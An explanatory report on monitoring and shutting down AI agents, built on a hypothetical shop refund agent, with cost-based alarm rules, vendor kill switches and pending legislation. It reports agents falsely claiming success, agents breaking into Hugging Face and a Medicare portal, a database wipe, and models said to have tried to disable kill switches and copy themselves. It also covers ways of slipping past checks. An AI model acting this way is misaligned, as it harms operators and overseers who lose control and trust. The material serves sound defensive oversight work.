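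Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing measures of success with measures of compliance. If customer ratings and rule-breaking rise together, the agent may be pleasing customers by giving them things it shouldn't. A shop that tracked only ratings would mistake this for an improvement.

This position paper does not test its proposals. It lists 14 categories of threat, most with several signals to watch, but does not estimate how many false alarms the signals would cause in total. At the shop, 40 independent checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would together flag about 3,300 harmless sessions a day. Records from the whole system are still worth collecting, because staff can consult them when they have another reason for suspicion, but most of the signals should not raise an alarm on their own.

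### Harm that looks like normal work

Suppose the agent pays one unjustified £40 refund a day. It uses the usual tool and a familiar payment company, and the amount is within its limit. The daily refund count normally varies by about 14, so one more makes no visible difference. Even the CUSUM chart, which adds up small shifts, would take about 300 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 500 days when nothing is wrong. Staff who read ten random refund conversations a day would find a bad one after about 20 days on average, if they recognised it.

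A series of permitted steps can also add up to a harmful result. A customer with a £40 kettle might receive a refund on Monday, store credit on Wednesday and a free replacement on Friday, each in a different session. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they give the customer £120. Checking each call or session separately will miss this. The shop needs a running total of refunds, credit and replacements for each order.

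A call that looks normal may also have the wrong content. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent summarises a meeting and emails the summary to a client, but it has mistaken a sarcastic remark for a formal agreement. The email goes to the right person through the right tool. Other agents may then read the summary in a shared memory and treat the agreement as a fact. Tool counts and destinations can't reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the summary with what people said in the meeting to find it.

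Agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks for agents, and compared what the agents claimed with the final state of the system. In some domains, agents reported success in 45–48% of failed runs, compared with 3% in telecom. Language models acting as judges were poor at spotting these false claims. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge.

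At the shop, the agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way without calling the refund tool. The log would show an ordinary session without a refund. The shop can catch many of these cases by searching the agent's replies for promised refunds and checking each one against the payment company's list.

No test of rates will find a harmful action that happens only once. If the agent emails a file of customer records to the wrong person, the day's total rises from 6,000 emails to 6,001, and the next day is normal again. A fixed rule on recipients and attachments can stop the email before it goes out, but only if someone thought of the rule beforehand.

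A moving baseline can miss slow change, so the shop also keeps a fixed one. But a fixed baseline helps only if the behaviour in it was acceptable. If the agent has overpaid refunds since its first day, the overpayments are part of the baseline and there is no drift to detect. Before accepting a baseline, staff should read a random sample of its sessions and check them against the shop's rules.

### How long discovery can take

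Two incidents in 2026 show how long an operator can take to find out what its agent has done. OpenAI says that during internal testing in July, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, relaying a Reuters report, says that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs on 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

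The second delay was much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, whose staff saw the message the next day. The review's scope suggests that the agent was in testing or training, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* said in September that this was unclear.

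The two incidents show that evidence can sit in the logs for days or weeks before anyone looks for it, and that the first warning may come from the victim. The shop should therefore give outsiders an address for reporting problems and have someone check it every day. The delays don't predict how long a shop would take to notice bad refunds, because both incidents involved break-ins by a developer's own agents.

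The shop should also keep its records long enough to investigate a late discovery. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have nothing to read on day 54. If it stored text only for sessions that triggered an alarm, it would have none for the sessions its monitoring missed. Keeping 90 days of prompts, with the repeated instructions stored once, would take about 23 gigabytes. That costs little, but the shop would hold its customers' private messages for longer, so it should restrict who can read them.

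## When should an alarm switch a category off automatically?

An alarm doesn't have to be reliable to justify a cheap precaution. The shop should stop an action when

$$p \times H > C$$

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the loss that stopping would cause. The break-even value of *p* is *C*/*H*.

If customers discover wording that makes the agent pay £400 refunds for undamaged goods, and 20 people an hour use it, the shop loses £8,000 an hour. Switching off refunds would cost about £60 an hour, or roughly £7 for each of the eight honest customers who would have to wait. Stopping the whole agent would cost about £1,200 an hour, or nearly £3 for each session.

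| Response | Cost per hour | Harm prevented per hour | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off refunds | £60 | £8,000 | 0.75% |
| Stop the whole agent | £1,200 | £8,000 | 15% |

An alarm that is true 0.9% of the time, like the shop detector's, is just reliable enough to justify switching off refunds, but not nearly enough to justify stopping the agent entirely.

The 15% figure comes from comparing a full stop with doing nothing. If all the harm comes from refunds, switching off refunds alone also prevents it, so a full stop costs £1,140 an hour more and prevents no more harm, even when the alarm is certainly true. A full stop makes sense when the harm spreads across several categories, when staff can't tell which category is at fault, or when the category switch isn't working.

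### A hundred alarms a day

The rule gives a strange result when the shop applies it to every alarm. The detector raises about 100 alarms a day. If they arrive at random and each one keeps refunds off for the following hour, the share of the day without refunds is

$$1 - e^{-100/24} \approx 98.5\%$$

The agent could then issue refunds for only about 22 minutes a day. This would cost the shop about £1,420 a day, still less than the £8,000 it would save if one alarm a day were true. Taken literally, these figures imply that the agent should not issue refunds at all and that the detector adds almost nothing.

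If that seems wrong, one of the figures is probably wrong. The £60 may be right for a single hour but too low if refunds stay off for a whole week, because customers who can't get their money back start to shop elsewhere. The £8,000 applies only if nobody else would have stopped the fault during the hour. If staff check each alarm within ten minutes, an automatic stop prevents only about £1,330 of harm. The stop also costs only £10, because it has to last only ten minutes, so the break-even probability is still 0.75%. But even with ten-minute stops, 100 alarms a day would keep refunds off half the time.

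The shop therefore needs a second limit, on the total time that false alarms can keep refunds off. A limit of 1% allows about three ten-minute stops every two days, or one hour-long stop every four days. An alarm that goes off more often than this should trigger a milder response than switching refunds off.

### From logging to a full stop

Requiring approval is one milder response. Suppose it costs £10 an hour in staff time and delays, and staff catch 80% of the bad refunds. It then prevents £6,400 of harm an hour and is worth doing when the alarm has more than a 0.16% chance of being true. To decide whether to go further, the shop should compare each response with the next milder one:

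$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stronger}} - C_{\text{milder}}}{H_{\text{stronger}} - H_{\text{milder}}}$$

Switching refunds off costs £50 an hour more than requiring approval, and prevents another £1,600 of harm if the alarm is true. It is therefore the better choice only when the chance that the alarm is true is above about 3.1%. An alarm that is true 0.9% of the time should make refunds require approval rather than switch them off.

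| Response | When to use it | Who triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Every tool call | The harness |
| Warn staff | An unusual rate or destination | The monitor, if staff have time to read the warnings |
| Require approval | An alarm with a 0.16–3.1% chance of being true | The monitor |
| Switch off the category | An alarm with a higher chance, such as a tenfold jump in emails | The monitor for refunds and email, and a person for the rest |
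| Stop the agent | Harm in several categories, or a category switch that isn't holding | A person, or the monitor if refunds still go out after the switch is off |

The thresholds depend on how well staff check the requests. If the shop's staff caught only 40% of the bad refunds, switching refunds off would become the better choice at about 1%. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and attributes this to approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

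Approval can also leave work unfinished. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 sessions (26%) when a simulated user had to confirm its actions, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. With only 27 sessions in the first group, chance could explain the gap. The same experiments show that an approval should apply to one exact version of a tool. When an outside tool changed after a user had approved it, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions if the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 if it was tied to a hash of the tool's description that the software checked at every call.

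Some actions happen too fast for any of these responses. According to TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point*, the agent in the PocketOS incident wiped a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, so no one could have stepped in. The article attributes the incident to excessive privileges, which is the right diagnosis for a single irreversible action.

Vendors differ in how much they automate. Okta says neither policy violations nor unusual behaviour will trigger its switch. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, flags an agent and lets a person either quarantine it or clear the flags. TechRadar reports that Trust3 AI's switch can also work automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

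Sweet Security's product takes automatic blocking furthest. According to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026), it learns what an agent normally does and blocks anything else in real time as unauthorised. If it counted every new domain as abnormal, it would interrupt about 40 of the shop's customers a day, usually over something harmless.

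### ServiceNow's three modes

ServiceNow sells software in which a change to a record, such as a support ticket, can start an AI agent. If someone sets up the trigger badly, the agent may run on the same ticket repeatedly, and the customer pays for every run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a control for this problem.

By default, the control looks for records that start the same agent five times within 24 hours. If at least 25 records do so, the day counts as a breach. A scheduled job checks the figures once a day, and its response depends on the mode:

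| Mode | First and second day of breach | Third day in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `off` | Records the activity only | Records the activity only |
| `warn_only` (default) | Emails a warning | Emails a warning |
| `enforce` | Emails a warning | Emails a final warning and turns off the trigger |

In its default mode, this kill switch never turns anything off. In `enforce` mode, it waits about two days after the first warning before shutting anything off. During the shop's refund fault, that delay would cost £384,000. The delay is more reasonable for ServiceNow's purpose, because a few days of wasted runs may do less harm than turning off a trigger that was doing useful work.

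A day on which 24 records each start an agent 1,000 times does not count as a breach, because the rule requires 25 records. The control also counts only how often an agent starts, so it would not detect an agent that starts once per ticket and pays the wrong refund every time.

The `warn_only` mode is worth copying as a trial. The shop could run a new automatic trigger for a month without letting it switch anything off, and have staff check each alarm. If one of 30 alarms was true, the best estimate of *p* would be 3.3%. With so few alarms, though, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 17%, so the shop should start by requiring approval for each switch-off and keep counting true and false alarms.

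### Stop the agent or redirect it?

CrowdStrike leaves the decision to people, and TechRadar reports that an authorised administrator will trigger CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch. The company has an interest in selling the switch. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, calls safe agents "a massive market opportunity" in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

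Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells tools for detecting and investigating attacks, so this argument favours its own products, but the cost rule supports it. If the shop had five similar agents and couldn't tell which one was paying the bad refunds, it would have to switch off refunds for all five. That would cost £300 an hour and raise the break-even probability from 0.75% to 3.75%. TechInformed says most organisations can't trace an action to the agent that started it.

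Check Point, another security company, wants the kill switch to be a last resort. According to the Finnish technology publication ETN, the company says software should immediately stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because people can't react fast enough. But Check Point thinks agents much more often cause trouble by pursuing their task too hard, for example by deleting files or using a forbidden tool when they meet an obstacle. Stopping such an agent also stops its useful work, and Check Point warns that people will find ways around a control that interrupts them too often.

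Check Point's alternative is to compare every planned action with the original task, block the dangerous ones and offer the agent a safe way to continue. Check Point also has a commercial interest here, because it sells a system for controlling what agents do at run time (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*, 2026).

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, shows how redirection can work. A second model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the software blocks it and sends the agent a short reason. The agent then proposes another action from the same point.

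Check Point ran an experiment comparing plain blocking with redirection, which offers the agent a safe alternative. ETN reports that redirection prevented attacks about as well as blocking did and let agents finish their tasks almost as often as they did with no security. This is weak evidence, because Check Point was testing its own approach and ETN gives no figures and doesn't name the models or tasks. ETN also notes that the experiment did not test a commercial product.

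*Environment Steering* (2026) has figures for a similar comparison. It tested the model Qwen3 235B on tasks that included attacks, using three sets of rules that differed only in what happened after a violation:

| After a violation | Successful attacks | Change in tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the whole run | About 0% | −36.2% |
| Tell the agent only that it has broken a security policy | About 0% | −10.5% |
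| Tell the agent which rule it has broken and how to continue | About 0% | +6.5% |

All three sets blocked the same actions, so redirecting the agent preserved more work without letting more attacks succeed. This comparison used only one model, and the result depends on having good rules. In another test, the model Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks with automatically written rules than without them, because the rules were too strict.

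A category switch is closer to the second and third rows than to the first, because the agent carries on after a refusal. Redirection depends on judging each refund correctly, whereas the switch depends only on recognising that a call is a refund. If the agent tries to refund £400 for a £40 kettle, redirection is clearly better, because the harness can reply with the correct price. But if customers have found wording that fools both the agent and the model that checks it, only the switch will stop the payments.

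Redirection also gives a hijacked agent another chance to find an action that gets through. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that attacks could get past some checks by changing only the form of an action. One check relied on a website's list of pages that automated visitors should avoid. When the experimenters moved the data to an unlisted address, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. The shop should therefore limit retries, perhaps to three, and then pass the customer to staff.

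Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, layers the approaches. It uses feedback to steer the agent during normal work and fixed access rules as a backstop when steering fails. This seems right for the shop too. CrowdStrike and Check Point disagree most clearly about hijacked agents: one lets an administrator decide when to stop them, and the other wants an automatic stop. If the administrator takes five minutes to decide, the refund fault costs the shop about another £670.

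### Suspending an agent when its model changes

*Recursive Governance*, which proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes, was written for banks and other financial institutions. It sorts agents into three tiers by risk and allows no exceptions for the top two. The risk score is

$$R = 0.6 \times (I \times A) + 0.4 \times T$$

Here *I* is the worst harm the agent could do, on a scale of 1 to 10, *A* is its independence, from 1 to 5, and *T* is a score for its tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to *T*, and one that takes irreversible actions adds 5. The shop's agent would score 19 for its tools and probably 4 for independence, because staff see only the exceptions. Any harm score from 4 to 8 would then put it in the second tier, so the shop would have to suspend it whenever its model changed.

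Before the agent could return, the shop would need at least 200 samples of its written reasoning (500 for the top tier), and people would have to approve at least 20 of them. If this took four hours, suspending the agent would cost £4,800, while switching off only refunds would cost £240. On the shop's figures, a full suspension is worthwhile only if the new version has more than a 15% chance of causing £8,000 of harm an hour. For switching off only refunds, the threshold is 0.75%. A 15% chance seems high for a routine update, but 0.75% is plausible.

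The shop can often avoid both problems by requesting a dated model and testing the new version while the old one serves customers. A suspension rule is more useful when the provider points a model name at a new version or redirects requests without the shop's approval. *Recursive Governance* would have the shop check for a new version once a day, so an untested model could run for almost 24 hours before the suspension. The harness could react at the first response by checking the name of the model served against a list of tested models. If the name isn't on the list, the harness can automatically require approval for refunds and email. This trigger should rarely give a false alarm, because it matches a name and uses no statistics.

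The paper's design also suspends an agent when its prompt hash doesn't match the registered one. An employee who corrected a typo without registering the new prompt would take the agent offline. It would be less disruptive for the harness to reject the unregistered prompt and keep using the last approved one.

For drift without a version change, *Recursive Governance* is less strict. An agent whose drift is slightly over the threshold keeps running during a review. It goes offline if its drift exceeds the threshold by more than 50%, or if the review stays open too long (five days for the second tier). In a simulation, this rule correctly separated ten normal agents from seven that had drifted. But the simulation used artificial data and no language model. It also doesn't show how the rule would handle borderline cases, because all seven drifted agents had reached at least 3.3 times the threshold.

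When one of the 17 agents in the simulation failed, the system blocked six others that depended on its output, directly or through another agent. A company running several agents could overlook this effect, but any estimate of the disruption from stopping an agent has to include the lost work of every agent that relies on it.

### When outsiders set off the switch

An automatic switch lets outsiders turn off part of the service. Suppose a rule turns off refunds for an hour whenever the harness refuses ten refund requests within an hour. Someone with a grudge could open ten chats, demand a refund in each one, and stop refunds for every customer. Keeping this up all day would cost the shop £1,440, or £28,800 if the rule stopped the whole agent.

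A web page can also trigger an automatic shutoff if it contains planted instructions that lead the agent to break a rule. In the *Environment Steering* experiment, ending the run at the first violation stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the shop could therefore succeed by triggering the shutoff.

The shop can make it harder to trigger a shutdown with false requests by starting with the narrowest response. The harness can end the suspicious session first, then block refunds for that customer's account or stop the agent from opening the page. It should switch off the whole category only when the alarm involves many unconnected customers. If the harness counts only customers who have paid for an order, someone would have to pay for ten orders to make ten false requests count.

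A daily cap on automatic stops also helps. After two stops in one day, the next alarm could require staff approval for each refund instead of switching refunds off. An attacker could trigger the two stops on purpose, but would then need staff to approve each bad refund.

### Who may turn refunds back on?

Anyone on duty should be able to switch refunds off, but only a few people should be able to switch them back on. Keeping refunds off by mistake costs £60 an hour, while turning them back on too early could cost £8,000. Under the cost rule, staff should restore refunds only when the chance that the fault remains is below 0.75%.

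PointGuard AI's *Implement Agent Kill Switches* advises companies to correct the cause before they restore an agent. An hour without problems is poor evidence that the cause is gone, since customers who were exploiting the agent may have stopped because they noticed that refunds were off. Stackwell's blog post *AI Agent Kill Switch* has a checklist for restoring an agent, which includes having a fix or containment in place, a plan for the backlog, and someone to review the first runs closely. It also suggests keeping risky tools restricted for a while if necessary.

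Starting with 1% of sessions suits email, because the agent sends so many messages, but it is too slow for refunds. If the fault persisted at its old rate, the agent would make only about one bad payment every five hours. The shop would learn faster by restoring refunds for everyone and having staff approve each one. Staff would then see a bad request about every three minutes, and the shop would pay it only if they missed the error. After a day without a bad request, the shop could allow automatic refunds below £50, and later the rest.

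Automatic stops also need a rule for when nobody responds. If refunds come back on after an hour, a true alarm at 3 a.m. protects the shop for only that hour. If they stay off until someone arrives, a false alarm could block refunds all night. The harness could instead require staff approval for refunds after the first hour, so that no money goes out until staff have checked the requests.

Turning a category back on should not erase its history. In ServiceNow's system, re-enabling a trigger resets the count, so a trigger that is still faulty goes through another three days of breaches before `enforce` mode turns it off again. The shop should use a stricter limit for the first week after a restart and switch refunds off at the first confirmed repeat of the fault.

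## What do security agencies and lawmakers ask for?

In public debate, "kill switch" can mean two different controls. Security agencies want operators such as the shop to be able to stop their own agents. Most of the American bills would require developers such as OpenAI to be able to stop a model for all of their customers at once. Such a law would do little to help the shop stop bad refunds, and a shutdown under it could take the shop's agent offline without warning.

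### Advice to operators

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. The agency is still working on the formal guidance that will replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the NCSC wants organisations to have an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. This switch stops the whole agent. The agency also recommends tightly managed access and a sandbox that restricts what the agent can do. These limits can work as category switches if staff can change them while the agent is running.

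Under the advice, organisations should also log, audit and monitor their agents as part of their normal security work, and be able to attribute each action to a specific system or user. The shop's log already records the agent and session behind each refund. But if the agent and the staff share one payment key, the payment company's records can't show which of them issued a refund.

On 1 May, the NCSC and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance", which amounts to continuous monitoring. It also advises them to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The shop, for example,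 could answer many questions about late parcels with an ordinary tracking page, which can't issue a refund by mistake.

The NCSC's own summary of the joint guidance sets a stricter test. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes its advice that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Few operators could pass this test if "understand" meant explaining every decision the model makes. A more practical test is whether the operator can find out what the agent did and stop it from doing it again.

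### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding, but its rules on stopping a system apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act therefore requires a stop for the whole system, and a category switch would be one way to intervene without using it. The safe-state condition matters for agents, which might otherwise stop halfway through a refund.

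High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Businesses that use these systems have to monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These rules don't require a statistical comparison between model versions, but one would help a business meet its duty to monitor.

The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk, because handling refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It probably would be high-risk if it also decided which customers could buy on credit. Six months of its event records would take up about 3.7 gigabytes.

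According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more directly links stopping a system to monitoring it. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls on organisations to monitor how a system behaves in production. It also calls on them to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and to decide in advance who is responsible for doing so.

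To apply this, the shop has to write down the intended use in some detail. "Handle customer complaints" is too vague to conflict with a doubled refund rate, but a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid does conflict with a £400 refund for a £40 kettle.

### A bill for operators

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to the controls the shop needs. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. These standards would help organisations "allow, deny, or revoke" an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Because this list separates actions from access, the standards could include a switch that turns off only refunds.

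Organisations would also monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits. This monitoring would catch many policy violations, but it could miss drift within the limits. For example, an agent allowed to refund up to £50 without approval can double the number of £40 refunds it issues without breaking a rule.

The bill also calls for a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, including those that employees start and those built into other companies' software. An operator can't switch off an agent it doesn't know about. Infoblox, which supports the bill, praises it for building on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox sells products for managing and securing that system, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

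The standards would be voluntary for most businesses, Common Dreams notes. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Gottheimer's office announced on 9 September that he and Mike Lawler had introduced the bill, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it as announced but not yet formally introduced.

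### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, concerns developers. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, to develop. The bill would cover a company only if the company offered others access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would be far below that revenue threshold.

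Each of these companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the whole system down

Developers need some monitoring to recognise a pattern of use before they can suspend it, but the bill doesn't require them to keep a baseline or check for drift.

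The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The bill itself would not require developers to take these steps, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes several of them as developers' duties.

Disabling a capability resembles a category switch, but it works in a different place, where the tool runs. For example, OpenAI could turn off the web search that runs on its servers. The shop's refund tool runs in the shop's code, so the shop is much better placed to turn off refunds and leave everything else running.

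After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to act in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Some of the incidents that would permit an order are very serious, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The shop's refund fault, at £8,000 an hour, would have to continue for more than a year to cause that much damage. Other triggers have no minimum level of harm, such as a system that pursues a goal nobody intended and changes its operating rules without permission. Read literally, that trigger could cover an agent that turned its own refunds back on.

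The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters cited the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during a test, so the definition may not cover it. A court might decide that the exception ended when the agents got out of the test environment, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

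### The AI Emergency Button Act and California's plan

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States, and the developer would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause further delay.

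In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. His office promoted this work as advancing the creation of a kill switch, but the order did not require anyone to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

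The experts also recommend requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and allowing state officials to order them to do it. The order would take effect immediately, although a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal therefore allows narrower measures than a full shutdown, but it does not require separate switches for different categories of action.

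Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. For comparison, OpenAI documented its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal at least 29 days before it told the agency responsible for the portal.

California can't yet order any of this. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation. He said he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

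### Who would have the authority?

The American proposals give the decision to four different parties:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | In the House since 23 July |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | When a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House since July |
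| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer judges it necessary | Blocked from the Senate's fast route on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency that the developer can't or won't contain | Draft legislation |

The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development.

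If several of these proposals became law, a developer could receive conflicting orders. For example, California might lift a shutdown while the federal government still wanted the model off. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Roll Call also reports that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, so AI remained under state laws and general statutes.

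Congress did not look close to an agreement in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills, and that the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

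### What happens to businesses that use the model?

TechRepublic raises the concern that a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would also affect businesses that had done nothing wrong. If the government ordered OpenAI to stop the model that the shop uses, the shop's agent would stop too, costing the shop about £1,200 an hour. OpenAI would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would then have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the process took the full seven days, the shop would lose about £200,000.

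To address this problem, the bill would require developers to notify users where practicable, and would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. An online shop isn't critical infrastructure, though, so it should make its own arrangements.

The shop could keep a second model from another provider ready, and should test it beforehand with the shop's own prompt and tools. If the shop has to change models in an emergency, it should require staff approval for refunds and emails at first. It would still need its own switches, because stopping the model doesn't stop emails already in the queue.

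Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because of how far such a mandate might reach. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue limit in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most such software, but doctors would still lose any that depended on a model the government had shut down.

### Copies that the developer doesn't control

Some models might resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a model could disable the switch, hide its motives or copy itself across the internet, and reports that developers have already caught models trying all three. A developer can stop copies on servers it controls without the model's cooperation, provided the model can't interfere with the controls. A copy on someone else's computer is much harder to stop because the developer has to find it first.

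Cloud companies such as Databricks may also run copies of a model on their servers, and an order to the developer might not stop those copies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department could send a separate order to a cloud company that earned at least $500 million from the model, but one that earned less would be exempt unless the department changed the definition.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. Under the bill, the department must consider how a developer makes its weights available when deciding which companies and systems to cover. That could bring more developers under the law, but they still couldn't recall copies others had downloaded. If the shop ran one of those copies on its own servers, only the shop could stop its agent quickly.
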